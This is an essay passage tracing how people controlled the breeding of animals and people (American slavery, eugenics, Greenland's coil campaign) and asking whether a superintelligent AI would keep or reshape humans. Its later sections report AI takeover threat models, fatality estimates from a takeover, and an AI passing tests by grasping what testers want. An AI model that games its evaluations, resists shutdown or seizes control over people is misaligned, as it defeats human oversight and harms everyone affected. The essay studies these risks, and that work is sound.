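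Selective breeding has long shaped what animals want. Belyaev's foxes came to want human company through breeding, and so, broadly, did dogs. If shaping an animal's wishes is always wrong, then even a happy dog has been wronged, which few people other than abolitionists would accept. But a dog still wants many things that its owner would rather not give it, whereas the caged hen would want nothing that her keeper would mind giving her. If she also had as much pleasure as a hen in a yard, someone who cared only about welfare would have no objection, and the remaining complaint would be about the keeper's power to decide what she wants.

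## What happened when people controlled other people's breeding?

Several societies have controlled whether, when and with whom some of their members had children. Unlike domesticated animals, the people they controlled could describe what it was like, and they have left testimony. Their history matters in its own right, and any comparison with livestock needs care because slaveholders used the same comparison to justify themselves.

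### Slaves and tame animals

Aristotle, in *Politics*, called the ox "the poor man's slave" and thought slaves and tame animals were useful in much the same way, since both serve with their bodies. He believed some people were slaves by nature and better off under a master. In the same passage he argued that tame animals are better off under human rule, "for then they are preserved". Budiansky also used preservation to argue for domestication, but he applied the argument only to animals.

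Aristotle thought nature would like to give slaves and free people different bodies, but he admitted that the opposite often happens. A farmer could tell a domestic sheep from a wild one by looking at it, but Greek armies enslaved free people when they captured a city, and those people were no different after their capture. Aristotle also reported that other thinkers considered slavery unjust because it rested only on law and force.

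Masters controlled people with methods that farmers used on livestock, including whips, chains, brands and castration. In *Slaves by Nature?* (1994), the historian Karl Jacoby suggested that keeping animals had given people the model for slavery. *Slavery*, a textbook account of the Roman Empire, mentions this idea but also points to war, which produced large numbers of prisoners. Early records suggest that the first slaves were captured women. Keeping livestock was not necessary for slavery. Peoples of the Pacific Northwest coast held slaves when their only domestic animals were dogs, so Jacoby's argument explains the methods of slavery better than its origin.

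### Virginia's law of 1662

In 1656 Elizabeth Key, the daughter of an Englishman and an enslaved African woman, won her freedom in Virginia, partly because of who her father was. Six years later the colony's assembly removed that ground for freedom by declaring that children would be "bond or free only according to the condition of the mother". Encyclopedia Virginia's *Negro womens children to serve according to the condition of the mother* (2020) explains that this reversed the usual common-law presumption that a child took the father's status.

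English law already had a similar rule for livestock, under which a calf belonged to the cow's owner. Under the new law, a man who fathered a child with a woman he owned also owned the child. Owners could therefore gain more workers without buying anyone, and slavery could continue even if the ships from Africa stopped coming.

The United States banned the import of enslaved people in 1808, but its enslaved population kept growing. According to *A History of the Slave-Breeding Industry in the United States*, traders forced more than 12.7 million Africans onto ships to the Americas and landed only 400,000 to 500,000 of them in what is now the United States. By 1860 about four million people were enslaved there, roughly nine for every person brought in.

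In much of the Caribbean, by contrast, deaths among enslaved people outnumbered births. Traders landed about a million Africans in Jamaica and shipped some of them on to other colonies. When Britain abolished slavery in the 1830s, only about 310,000 people were enslaved in Jamaica. Sugar planters worked people to exhaustion, tropical diseases killed many, and for a long time planters found it cheaper to buy more adults than to raise children.

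Defenders of American slavery argued that the growth of the enslaved population proved that owners treated people humanely. The contrast with Jamaica suggests that slavery on the mainland was less deadly, but a population can grow quickly while many of its children die. *Slave Breeding* (Sutch, 1986) cites an estimate that enslaved infants died at a higher rate than infants in the poorest populations of the 1980s. The enslaved population still grew by more than 2% a year because women had so many children. None of those four million people could legally leave, refuse work, marry or keep their children if an owner objected.

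### Sold south

As tobacco land in the upper South wore out and cotton spread westwards, slaveholders in Virginia and Maryland had more workers than they needed, while planters in Mississippi and Louisiana wanted more. *Economics of American Negro Slavery* reports that Virginia and Mississippi each had about 78 enslaved people for every 100 whites in 1820, but that by 1860 Virginia had 47 and Mississippi 123.

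Some owners moved west with everyone on their plantation, but many sold young people to traders. Richard Sutch, an American economic historian, compared the 1850 and 1860 censuses by age and sex. He estimated how many enslaved people in each state would have survived the decade and counted the shortfall as people whom owners had sent elsewhere. The losses were highest among those who had been about 15 to 24 when they left. If whole plantations had moved together, children and older adults would have left at similar rates.

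*The Economics of African American Slavery* (Sutch, 2018) calculates a teenager's chance of being sold to a trader during the 1850s by combining these figures with an estimate that traders bought 60% to 70% of the people taken across state lines.

| State | Chance of sale to a trader within the decade |
|---|---|
| Maryland | 12–16% |
| Virginia | 11–14% |
| North Carolina | 9–10% |
| South Carolina | 8–11% |

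In the states that lost enslaved people to the trade, half of those sold were 16 or younger. A teenager from Maryland might wait in a Baltimore jail, be taken in chains into a ship's hold, spend perhaps 30 days at sea, and be auctioned again in New Orleans. The parents usually never saw their child again, and their younger children faced the same risk of being sold.

### Did owners deliberately breed people?

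Abolitionists accused owners in the upper South of breeding people for this market. Some owners angrily denied it, while others boasted in private about their "breeders". Historians have argued about it for more than a century, partly because they have used the term "slave breeding" in different ways. Sutch defines it as interference by owners in the sexual lives of enslaved people that was meant to increase the number of children and did so. This definition covers rewards, threats and pressure to marry early as well as forced mating.

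The first historians to discuss the charge that slave owners bred people for sale rejected it. Winfield Collins argued in 1904 that raising children for sale could not have been profitable, and that most owners sold people because they had gone bankrupt. In 1918 Ulrich Phillips said he had found "no shred of supporting evidence". Phillips was an influential scholar but also, as Sutch writes, a racist and an apologist for slavery. Frederic Bancroft later searched southern newspapers, and Kenneth Stampp searched plantation papers. Both found owners who valued fertile women highly and rewarded mothers for having more children. Bancroft also found some who punished women for having too few.

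These papers are good evidence of what some owners wanted, but not of how often owners forced people to have sex, because planters had reason not to write that down.

In 1958 the economists Alfred Conrad and John Meyer estimated that slave owners earned a yearly return of 7% to 8% on the price of an enslaved woman, counting both her work and the value of her children. Thomas Jefferson had reasoned the same way in 1820, when he wrote that a woman who had a child every two years was more profitable than the best man on the farm. The profit gave owners a motive to interfere in enslaved people's reproduction, but it does not show that they did, because they could also profit from children born without their interference.

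In *Time on the Cross* (1974), Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman called the systematic breeding of enslaved people for the market a myth. They argued that forcing people to mate would have caused despair and resistance, and that owners had more to gain from stable families. Engerman later suggested that leaving couples alone might have produced the most children.

Sutch tested the idea on the 1860 census returns of 2,588 farms with enslaved workers. Enslaved women in the states that sold people had on average seven surviving children, close to the highest fertility ever recorded. Owners could hardly have raised that figure much, but they could get more children from the same number of field workers by keeping more women and fewer men. On farms in the selling states with at least one woman, Sutch found 1.3 women for every man, although the two sexes were about equal in number in the population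 as a whole. On a third of the larger farms in those states, there were more than 1.5 women for every man.

Suppose a farm has ten men and ten women, and each woman has three surviving children, or 1.5 children for every adult on the farm. If the owner instead keeps six men and 14 women, and each woman has only 2.7 surviving children, the ratio rises to almost 1.9. In Sutch's sample, women had somewhat fewer children where men were scarce, as Engerman's argument implies, but owners still ended up with more children for each adult they had to feed.

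The surplus of women on larger farms in the census may not have been planned. The missing men were mostly working outside farming or were their owner's only enslaved worker, and demand for men in those places could have caused the surplus. The surplus is also weak evidence of who fathered the women's children. Some women had husbands on neighbouring farms, though historians disagree about how many.

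The best evidence of coercion is the testimony of people who had been enslaved. In the 1930s, interviewers working for the federal government recorded the memories of more than 2,000 of them. Rose Williams said that when she was about 16, her owner in Texas ordered her to live with a man named Rufus. She drove Rufus out of the cabin with a poker. The owner then told her that he had paid a great deal for her because he wanted her to have children, and he threatened to have her whipped, so she gave in. She left Rufus after the war and never married. Another woman, Maggie Stenhouse, described men whom owners rented out to father children.

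These interviews prove that forced mating happened, but they cannot show how common it was. Most of the speakers had been children under slavery, and some repeated what older people had told them. But most of the interviewers were white southerners, and many people would not have told them about rape.

Later historians have relied more on such testimony. Gregory Smithers, in *Slave Breeding* (2012), studied how Black Americans remembered the practice and passed on those memories. For many of them, the term meant sexual violence and broken families, which an economic definition leaves out. Daina Ramey Berry, in *The Price for Their Pound of Flesh* (2017), examined testimony alongside the prices that owners and appraisers put on people from before birth until after death. Berry has also argued that forced mating was a form of sexual violence against men as well as women. Historians can learn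 from prices what buyers hoped to gain from a woman's children, and from memories what people suffered and feared, but they can't use either to count the cases.

Sutch concludes that only a minority of slave owners deliberately interfered with reproduction, but they probably did so enough to make the enslaved population grow faster. He thinks most women escaped forced mating. They still knew that their owner could legally do to them what others had done elsewhere, and being subject to that power is domination in the political sense. Their best protection was to marry early and have many children, which also made their owner richer.

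### Eugenics

Francis Galton, who had listed the conditions for domesticating an animal, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving humanity by influencing who has children. Unlike most slaveholders, eugenicists wanted to change the traits of later generations.

Indiana passed the first American sterilization law in 1907. Virginia followed in 1924, and officials chose a young woman named Carrie Buck to test the law in court. Her foster family had sent her to a state institution after she became pregnant, and she later said that their nephew had raped her. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court allowed her sterilization by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough", meaning Carrie, her mother and her baby, Vivian. Vivian made her school's honour roll and died of an illness at eight. Doctors also sterilized Carrie's sister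 Doris, who thought she was having her appendix out and learned the truth only in old age.

American doctors sterilized more than 60,000 people under such laws, about a third of them in California. Some states continued into the 1970s.

Germany's law of July 1933 allowed special courts to order sterilization for schizophrenia, epilepsy, hereditary deafness, alcoholism and the vague diagnosis of "feeble-mindedness". Doctors sterilized about 400,000 people, and from 1939 the regime murdered disabled patients.

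The SS also tried to increase births among people it considered racially valuable. Its Lebensborn association, founded in 1935, ran maternity homes where unmarried women could give birth in secret if they and the fathers passed a racial examination. Thousands of children were born in these homes. Historians have found no good evidence that the SS paired off couples there, although popular accounts describe the homes as stud farms. Lebensborn also helped place children whom the Germans had kidnapped from Poland and other occupied countries.

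Even on the eugenicists' own assumptions, sterilization was a slow way to change a population. Suppose one person in 100 has a condition that appears only in people who inherit two copies of a gene variant. The variant makes up a tenth of all copies of the gene, and 18% of people carry one copy without symptoms. If doctors sterilize everyone with the condition in every generation, the variant's frequency after *n* generations is *q* ÷ (1 + *nq*), where *q* is the starting frequency. The condition declines quickly at first, to one person in 121 after one generation. But reducing it to one in 100,000 takes about 306 generations, or more than 7,000 years, because healthy carriers keep passing on the variant. The British geneticist Reginald Punnett published a similar calculation in 1917. The real programmes would have done even less, since "feeble-mindedness" was not one condition with one genetic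 cause.

The Oneida Community, a religious commune in New York State, came closer to selective breeding. Its members rejected exclusive marriage, and from 1869 to 1879 a committee decided which of them could have children together. The founder, John Humphrey Noyes, favoured people he considered spiritually advanced. About 58 children were born, and Noyes fathered around ten of them.

Members had joined or stayed by choice, but the young women who took part signed a statement that they belonged first to God and then to Noyes. A later study found that unusually few of the children had died young, but they also had good food and devoted care, so their survival is no evidence that the committee had chosen well. Noyes fled to Canada in 1879, and the members soon took up ordinary marriage.

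### Greenland

Denmark's birth control campaign in Greenland aimed to reduce the number of births, not to select particular traits. Better housing and health care had made the population grow quickly, and officials worried about the cost. Doctors tested intrauterine devices in 1966 and 1967 and then fitted them widely, though nobody knows how many of the women and girls had agreed. The Associated Press's *Hundreds of Greenlandic women and girls were forcibly given contraception* (2025) reports that as many as 4,500 had received a device by the mid-1970s, reportedly half of all those who could have children.

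In an official inquiry, 354 women described 488 occasions between 1960 and 1991 when they had received a coil or a contraceptive injection. Nearly all were between 12 and 37 at the time, and one was younger than 12. According to Rigsombudsmanden i Grønland's *Orientering nr. 17/2025* (2025), the researchers judged that most of the women had not consented to a coil.

*Uvildig udredning af antikonceptionspraksis i Kalaallit Nunaat i perioden 1960-1991* (Jensen, Jensen and colleagues, 2025), the inquiry's report, records that women fitted with coils described severe pain, heavy bleeding and infections that scarred their fallopian tubes. One received her coil at 13, two years before her first period. When girls asked doctors to remove the coils, some doctors refused because the girls might become pregnant, so girls told one another how to pull them out. Of the 354 women, 63 never had children,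 though the researchers do not know how many had wanted them. Some said their partners had beaten or shamed them for being childless.

The women came forward themselves, so they may not be typical of everyone who had a coil. But their accounts agree on many details, and medical files from the time could hardly have included shame that the women had told nobody about.

The governments of Denmark and Greenland apologised in August 2025, and the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, apologised in person in Nuuk the following month. In her speech, *Mette Frederiksens undskyldningstale til ofrene i spiralsagen* (2025), she told the women that they had been wronged because they were Greenlanders. All Things Nordic's *Denmark Approved Compensation for Greenlandic Women Subjected to Contraception Without Consent* (2026) reports that parliament passed a compensation law on 27 August 2026. Each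 woman can receive 300,000 kroner, about $46,500. Baker (2026), in *Denmark passes compensation bill for thousands of Inuit in Greenland*, quotes the Greenlandic member of parliament Qarsoq Høegh-Dam, who objected that women had died while waiting for the money.

The next day Greenland's government released two expert reports on whether the campaign had been genocide, which under the United Nations convention can include measures to prevent births within a group. The experts had started as one team but split. Both reports found that the women's right to private life had been violated, according to Cyprus Mail's *Forced birth control in Greenland ‘did not constitute genocide’* (2026).

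The two pairs of experts disagreed about intent. One pair found no evidence that anyone had meant to destroy the Greenlandic population and concluded that there had been no genocide. Greenland's government rejected their report for falling below scientific standards. Okkels (2026) reports in *Var det folkedrab?* that the other pair, Miriam Cullen and Dalee Sambo Dorough, left open whether there had been genocide. According to the Associated Press's *Reports split over whether forced contraception of Indigenous women, girls was genocide* (2026), they could not establish intent from the contraception cases alone and wanted a wider study of how Denmark had treated Greenlandic families.

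### Why no domesticated human population resulted

Domestication requires inherited change as well as control. American slavery lasted longer than any of the eugenic programmes, so it is the best case for studying why control over people's reproduction did not produce a domesticated population.

The first recorded Africans arrived in English Virginia in 1619, and slavery ended 246 years later, in 1865. That is about ten human generations of 25 years. By their tenth generation, 18% of Belyaev's foxes were in the tamest class. But few families were enslaved in America for all ten generations. About half of the Africans taken to the mainland arrived after the mid-1700s, so their descendants had been there for only four or five generations at emancipation.

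The larger difference is in selection. Belyaev's team let only a small minority of foxes, the tamest, breed. Slaveholders wanted enslaved people to have as many children as possible, so they had a reason to let nearly everyone become a parent. Owners often sold people who resisted, but the buyers also wanted them to have children.

Suppose, contrary to the evidence, that owners had prevented the most defiant 5% of people in each generation from having children, and that defiance was as heritable as tameness is in foxes (0.35). The remaining 95% would have been about 0.11 standard deviations less defiant than the average for their whole generation. Their children would have been 0.04 standard deviations less defiant, and after ten generations the total change would have been about 0.4. The foxes could change by 0.6 standard deviations in a single generation.

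Enslaved people were also not a closed population, because new captives arrived from Africa for almost two centuries and white men fathered many children with women who could not safely refuse. On average, around a fifth of African Americans' ancestry today is European.

Enslaved people also resisted in ways that no animal could. They ran away, married partners on other farms, and used cotton root to prevent or end pregnancies. In 1723 Virginia passed a law against conspiracies and insurrections by enslaved people. Owners enforced obedience through violence and the threat of sale, and their control weakened as soon as people had a chance to escape. During the Civil War hundreds of thousands fled to the Union army, and about 180,000 Black men fought in it.

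Human generations are also long compared with a breeder's career. Trut saw more than thirty generations of foxes, while a planter who owned people for thirty years saw little more than one generation grow up. Thirty human generations would take about 750 years. The Oneida community planned births for ten years, and the oldest children born in Lebensborn homes were not yet ten when the Nazi regime fell.

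## Would a more powerful AI keep humans, and would it change them?

The people who controlled other people's breeding were no cleverer than those they controlled, and none of them stayed in charge for thirty generations. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task, might not have either limit. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. But the researcher Ege Erdil, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), gives about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

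### Would it need people?

Butler expected machines to treat humans well because they would need people to feed and repair them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect this need to end. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone.

A common argument that AI would keep humans around is that cars did not wipe out horses. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, on the book's website, answers that some horses survived the collapse in their numbers because they were still useful, and others because people loved them. It adds that fewer would have survived if people could have bought artificial horses that were cheaper to own, more fun to ride and more affectionate. Soares had similarly argued earlier, in *But why would the AI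 kill us?*, that an AI would keep people only if it enjoyed having them around more than it enjoyed whatever it could build out of their parts.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could stay useful. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, they note that a human and a computer playing chess together now do worse than the computer alone, and that doctors who combine their judgement with an AI's diagnosis often do worse than the AI alone. If a superintelligence wanted a variety of opinions, it could design AI minds that differ more than humans do and need fewer resources to run.

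*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* also rejects the hope that an AI would keep people for one quality it valued. The AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber thought that an AI with a taste for simple explanations would love humans, who are good at finding them. The paper applies the same reasoning to symmetry. An AI that loved symmetry might prize human bodies, but it could get more symmetry by cloning the most symmetrical person alive and storing the clones with as few resources as possible, much as farmers who wanted eggs did with hens.

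A more powerful AI could gain from trading with humans even if it were better at everything, but that doesn't guarantee that humans would earn enough to live on. Suppose the land that feeds one person could instead power machines that do the work of a thousand people. If the AI owns the land and uses it to feed that person in return for a day's work, it loses the work of 999 others. If the person owns the land and the AI respects that ownership, the person can live on the rent. People, unlike horses, own property, and their survival by trade would therefore depend on keeping it.

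Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* argues that an AI clever enough to want to survive would realise that it needed people. Without them, squirrels would chew through cables, cooling fans would break and nobody would pay for the servers. Trying to exterminate people would also provoke sabotage and guerrilla war. This may well be true of an early AI, but an AI would need people for maintenance only until robots could mend cables and build more robots.

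*what would power seeking misaligned agi actually do* uses bees as an example of a weaker species that a much stronger one has reason to protect. Humans could wipe bees out, but look after them because they depend on them to pollinate crops. The example is only partly reassuring, because it doesn't show whether people would keep protecting bees if they invented a cheaper way to pollinate crops.

When American horses became less useful, their numbers fell at first largely because owners bred fewer of them. Humans decide for themselves whether to have children and can grow their own food, so losing their usefulness would affect them somewhat differently. An AI with no use for people would endanger them mainly by taking something they need to live, such as land, energy or the atoms in their bodies. Humans would then be more like the aurochs, which lost its grazing to cattle, than the working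 horse.

### Would it care slightly?

An AI that had no use for people might still spare them if it cared about them a little. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, made this case to Soares in an online exchange in 2023. He argued that humans care slightly about creatures too weak to bargain with them. People kill cows for some benefit, he said, but would not do so for an arbitrarily small one. He thought humanity would spend far more than a millionth of its resources to give weak creatures what they want. Since humans are the only highly intelligent species we know of, he saw little basis for confidence that AIs would care a million times less.

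Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so even a millionth of the Sun's output would be roughly 2,200 times what the planet receives. An AI that could build collectors around the Sun would lose very little by leaving Earth its share.

At first, however, Earth would be nearly all the AI had, and sparing people would slow it down. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that the delay would be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. If an AI could use resources for ten billion years, it would lose about one part in 120 billion of that time to a month's delay. That loss would hardly matter to a patient AI but might matter a great deal to an impatient one.

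Yudkowsky thinks humans became kind through a series of accidents. For example, their ancestors had to trade favours, and they understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. Christiano replied that if ten accidents each made humans kinder, other minds would probably have had some of their own. He added that AI systems learn by imitating humans, many of whom are kind, and that developers reward them for being kind to users. But he accepted one argument on the other side. Evolution shaped humans while they were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. If kindness lowered the AI's performance in training at all, enough training would remove it.

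Christiano is not optimistic about AI in general. In the same exchange, he estimated a roughly 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

Greenblatt guessed that an AI that had taken over would have an 85% chance of having at least a small motive to keep people alive, and that a small motive would fail to save them about 20% of the time. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70% chance that the AI would care slightly and that this would be enough to protect people as it expanded its industry. Many people could still die in the takeover itself. Overall, he expected about half of all people to die if AI took over, with a 25% chance of extinction. One reader replied that the chance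 of the AI caring even a little was no more than 10% to 15%, and nobody has data that could settle the disagreement.

Greenblatt suggests that slight concern for humans might fail to protect them, partly because if several AIs were racing to expand, one that made room for humans might fall behind the others. The history of the aurochs is relevant here. Polish kings wanted the last herd to live, but it still had to compete for grazing with the cattle of villagers who had other priorities.

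Many people care about chickens more than slightly, but the poultry industry still crowds and kills them by the billion because people want cheap meat. Slight concern protects an animal best when nobody gains much by harming it. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that an AI would have no use for people, provided the AI doesn't badly want the resources people need to live.

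### What slight concern might do to people

Soares mainly replied that an AI could care about people in ways that ruined them. It might grant every wish within a small budget, so that only the most careful people survived unharmed. Even if people agreed to each change, they might end up as something they would have rejected at the start. He asked what an AI devoted to satisfying preferences would do with a baby, whose preferences are hardly formed.

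He also doubted that humans care about weak creatures in the way Christiano meant. He thought that people who met a young alien civilisation would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than give it what it wanted. One reply to Christiano made the same point about fish. Its writer might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same five dollars could turn them into creatures that understood friendship.

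*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* compares an AI that wants to preserve humanity with people who want to conserve nature. Even people who love nature might rid it of parasites that eat their hosts alive if they could. The AI might likewise preserve an edited version of humanity. It could also hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nematode worms as people and build a paradise for them instead.

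Soares moved some way towards Christiano during the exchange, which he said had made him think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep existing humans and "warp them in some direction it prefers, rather than killing them". He thus concedes that people might survive, but in a way that makes survival sound less reassuring. Greenblatt counts some of these outcomes as deaths in his estimates, including one in which an AI rewires people's brains so that they approve of it.

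Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place, thought an AI might care more about an idealised human than about actual ones. For example, an AI trained on internet text might be most attached to a mind far better than any person at producing such text. He also expected ideas such as kindness to change beyond recognition as an AI thought harder about them. He compared this to how people once worried about what the gods wanted, while their descendants do not feel cruel for having stopped.

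Christiano answered that people who are kind in the ordinary sense consider what the recipients of their help want. If people try to help some creatures and the creatures hate it, most people try something else. You can tell that someone doesn't want you to kill them without a complete theory of what they would want on reflection. He thought that only people with unusual moral theories, such as some utilitarians, would impose help that its recipients considered as bad as murder.

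Christiano is right that not killing people is a much easier target than giving them the best possible future. But his answer assumes that the AI cares about what people want. An AI could instead have a small fondness for human faces or conversation, which would give it no reason to ask people what they want. *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of resources allocated"* defends the view that kindness based on what people want is fairly natural, but concedes that if small motives matter, so do small, odd wishes to use the Earth for something else.

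### What people did with wolves

Dogs are one example of how a more powerful species treats animals it is fond of. Humans did not kill off the wolves that lived near them, and they came to love the descendants of some of those wolves. They also changed those descendants a great deal. Much of the early change may have suited both species, since a dog that is at ease with people gets fed and is less likely to be killed.

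Modern pedigree breeding looks more like Habryka's worry. Bulldog breeders pursued their ideal of the breed in ways that harmed the dogs. Most of them presumably liked their dogs, but that did not lead them to ask what a dog would choose.

Christiano could reply that people, unlike dogs, can object to a breeding plan. That difference is important, but owners ignore many of the preferences that dogs do express. When a dog strains towards a possible mate, its owner usually pulls it back.

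*Are we the Wolves now?* compares humans to the wolves that people domesticated, and lists traits an AI might select for in humans, including obedience, calmness, skill at particular tasks, and bodies that need less food. It ends with the question of whether a few wolf packs would be allowed to survive. People have let some actual wolves survive, but dogs outnumber them by thousands to one. If an AI treated humans the same way, there might be a great many altered people and few unaltered ones.

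### Dependence through convenience

The Mercatus essay predicts that people will become dependent on AI without a takeover, because it will be useful. It compares AI to roads. Motorways cut through neighbourhoods and destroyed communities, but so many people now rely on them that even the most damaging are hard to remove. AI could become as hard to give up. The essay also predicts that AI will reward good behaviour. Law-abiding people would ride in robotaxis, while felons, dissidents and their families would be blacklisted from banks and flights.

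The computer scientist Matt Jones (2026) described a gentler version in *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London. He began with his dogs, who have good food, health care and affection in surroundings he controls. He then imagined human lives modelled on those of pets. In a "dog" life, AI orders the groceries and detects illness before symptoms appear, and people gradually lose the habit of providing for themselves. In a "cat" life, AI helps but people can refuse it and leave. In a "fish" life, AI runs the whole environment, and people stay healthy only as long as nothing goes wrong.

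Jones was most worried about sensors that watch old people at home and report unusual behaviour to others. His team at Swansea University instead built a system that showed older people the data from their own homes, as heat maps, objects and stories, so they could decide what to make of it. Both systems may collect similar information, but the Swansea system gives control of it to the older people rather than to others.

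Dependence on AI is not domestication in the full sense, because nobody controls whom people have children with and the changes it causes in people are not inherited. A person who can no longer cook or find the way home without an AI may have children who learn to do both. Dependence on a machine also differs from dependence on a keeper, as long as the machine has no aims of its own and its owners face laws and competitors.

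The commensal pathway is a better comparison, because people took control of breeding last, when many of the animals could no longer easily leave. Human dependence on AI could likewise matter most because it makes control possible later. If people had already handed over their farms, power stations and armies for convenience, an AI trying to take control would not need to fight for it.

### AI as the domesticated party

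At present, humans select the AIs. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* defines a domesticated animal as one whose reproduction humans control, and argues that AI is domesticated by this standard. Companies decide which systems to build and release, and they try to remove behaviour that customers or regulators dislike. The essay argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, but that breeders made dogs friendly by refusing to breed from those that bit people.

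The essay's model for AI is a cow in Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, which comes to the table and recommends parts of its own body to the diners. The essay argues that AI should be as willing to let people switch it off as the cow is to be eaten. It admits that breeders have never produced this willingness in real animals. Pigs still struggle when someone tries to kill them, even after thousands of years of domestication.

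The economist Tyler Cowen also compares the relationship to that between humans and dogs, but he is less sure who is in charge. In *The canine model of AGI*, published on Marginal Revolution, he suggests that dogs manipulate humans very successfully, since people buy them toys, pay for their surgery and help them raise their puppies. He expects chatbots that please their users to succeed similarly, spreading through recommendations and marketing. He predicts a partnership in which people spend rather too much on their bots and enjoy the affection they get back.

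Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, objects that companies and armies are competing to build the most powerful AI, in a competition that works like natural selection. A firm that releases a slightly less obedient but much more capable system may beat its rivals. Human Progress replies that people still choose which systems survive. That is true, but people also chose which dogs to breed, and they bred some to fight.

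A breeder must also be able to tell which animals are tame. Belyaev's team could trust a fox that wagged its tail, because the fox did not know the test decided whether it would breed. A capable AI might understand what its testers were looking for and behave accordingly, so selection could favour systems that are good at passing tests. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a system can behave well in training and still act very differently once it has far more options.

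Human control over AI's reproduction may also be weakening. Lifland and colleagues cite an estimate by the research organisation METR that progress at the AI company Anthropic is now about twice as fast as it used to be, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. People still decide what to release. But if AI systems do most of the work of designing and testing their successors, the people in charge will mostly be approving the systems' choices rather than selecting traits themselves, as animal breeders do.

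### Which features of domestication carry over

People kept most large domestic animals for food, materials or work. If an AI needs nothing that people produce, it will have no motive to crowd them together as farmers crowd chickens, but it will also lack a farmer's motive to keep them alive. Pets and protected wildlife are then better comparisons than cattle. The farm comparison fits best while AI still needs human labour, and people might not be comfortable during that period.

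If a more powerful AI changed humans, it probably would not rely on slow breeding, as people did with domestic animals. An AI that could wait might not mind how slowly humans reproduce, but gene editing could change people in one generation. It might not bother with heredity if it could alter adults through drugs, brain surgery or very good persuasion. Bulldogs changed gradually enough for some people to notice the damage and object, though breeders largely ignored them. If a whole human generation were changed quickly, there might be nobody left who remembered what people were like before.

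Humans and AI already share a language, which wolves and humans never did. People could tell an AI exactly what they wanted, so it would have less excuse for misunderstanding them than a farmer has for misreading a cow. This strengthens Christiano's case if the AI wants to know what people want. But speaking doesn't protect people from someone who has decided not to listen, as some girls in Greenland found when they asked doctors to remove their contraceptive coils. An AI could also use language to persuade people to want what it intends to give them, which a shepherd cannot do with a sheep.

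People might have several AI keepers, just as animals have had many keepers. According to the Mercatus essay, an AI would create others with different strategies, and each would reward its own human partners. Whether this would help people depends on what the AIs compete for. A village dog gains from having several households to beg from, because it can leave one for another. Broiler chickens have many thousands of competing owners but gain nothing from the competition, because they cannot leave and the owners compete to sell cheap meat.

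## Would humans who were kept well still be free?

In *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about an early robot, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky warned that if computers ever got control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it. "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets." He was thinking of computers that ran an economy or a country's defences, and thought switching one off would be like cutting off the country's food supply. He also expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, which was far too soon.

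Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, once feared that computers would replace people, but TIME's *Apple's Co-founder* reports that by 2015 he thought their rule would "turn out really good for humans". He said machines would be clever enough to see that they had to preserve nature, and that humans are part of nature. ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets* reports that he thought people should want to be "the family pet", and that he had started feeding his own dog steak and chicken every night on the principle of "do unto others".

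Wozniak's dog probably had a good life. Whether it was free depends on what freedom is.

### Freedom as having no master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit revived the Roman idea that a free person is someone without a master. In *Republicanism* (1997), he wrote that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other could make. "Arbitrary" here means that nothing forces the stronger party to consider the other's interests or opinions.

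Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, describes an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics but lets the worker speak freely at election time. The worker can speak, but only with the employer's permission, and so is not free. A horse given free rein is in the same position. It may go where it likes, but the rider can take up the reins at any moment (Shand, 2014, *Just Freedom*, a review of Pettit's book of the same name).

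Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to the other because of the other's power to interfere. The test concerns reasons rather than feelings, since a timid person may be afraid of someone harmless and a brave slave may not fear the master. Security need not be absolute, so social norms or the fear of losing others' respect may be enough to restrain a rich neighbour.

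*Freedom and Actual Interference* disputes this account and defends the older view that only actual interference reduces freedom. On this view, a law can increase freedom overall if it prevents more interference than it causes. By the same reasoning, humans might be freer under an AI than they are now if it mostly left them alone and stopped them from coercing one another.

### Sparrow's argument

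Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's account to superintelligence. People who worry about such an AI generally assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. If so, it could interfere in people's choices at will, and humans would survive only because it did not want to harm them. Sparrow concludes that it would dominate them however friendly it was, and that researchers should reconsider developing AI at all.

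One objection is that a friendly AI would interfere only in people's interests. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. He agrees that it would be better if the AI asked people what they wanted and then carried it out, as a civil service does for a government. But citizens can check a government because they can overthrow it as a last resort. Humans would have no such power over a superintelligence, so it would consult them only because it chose to.

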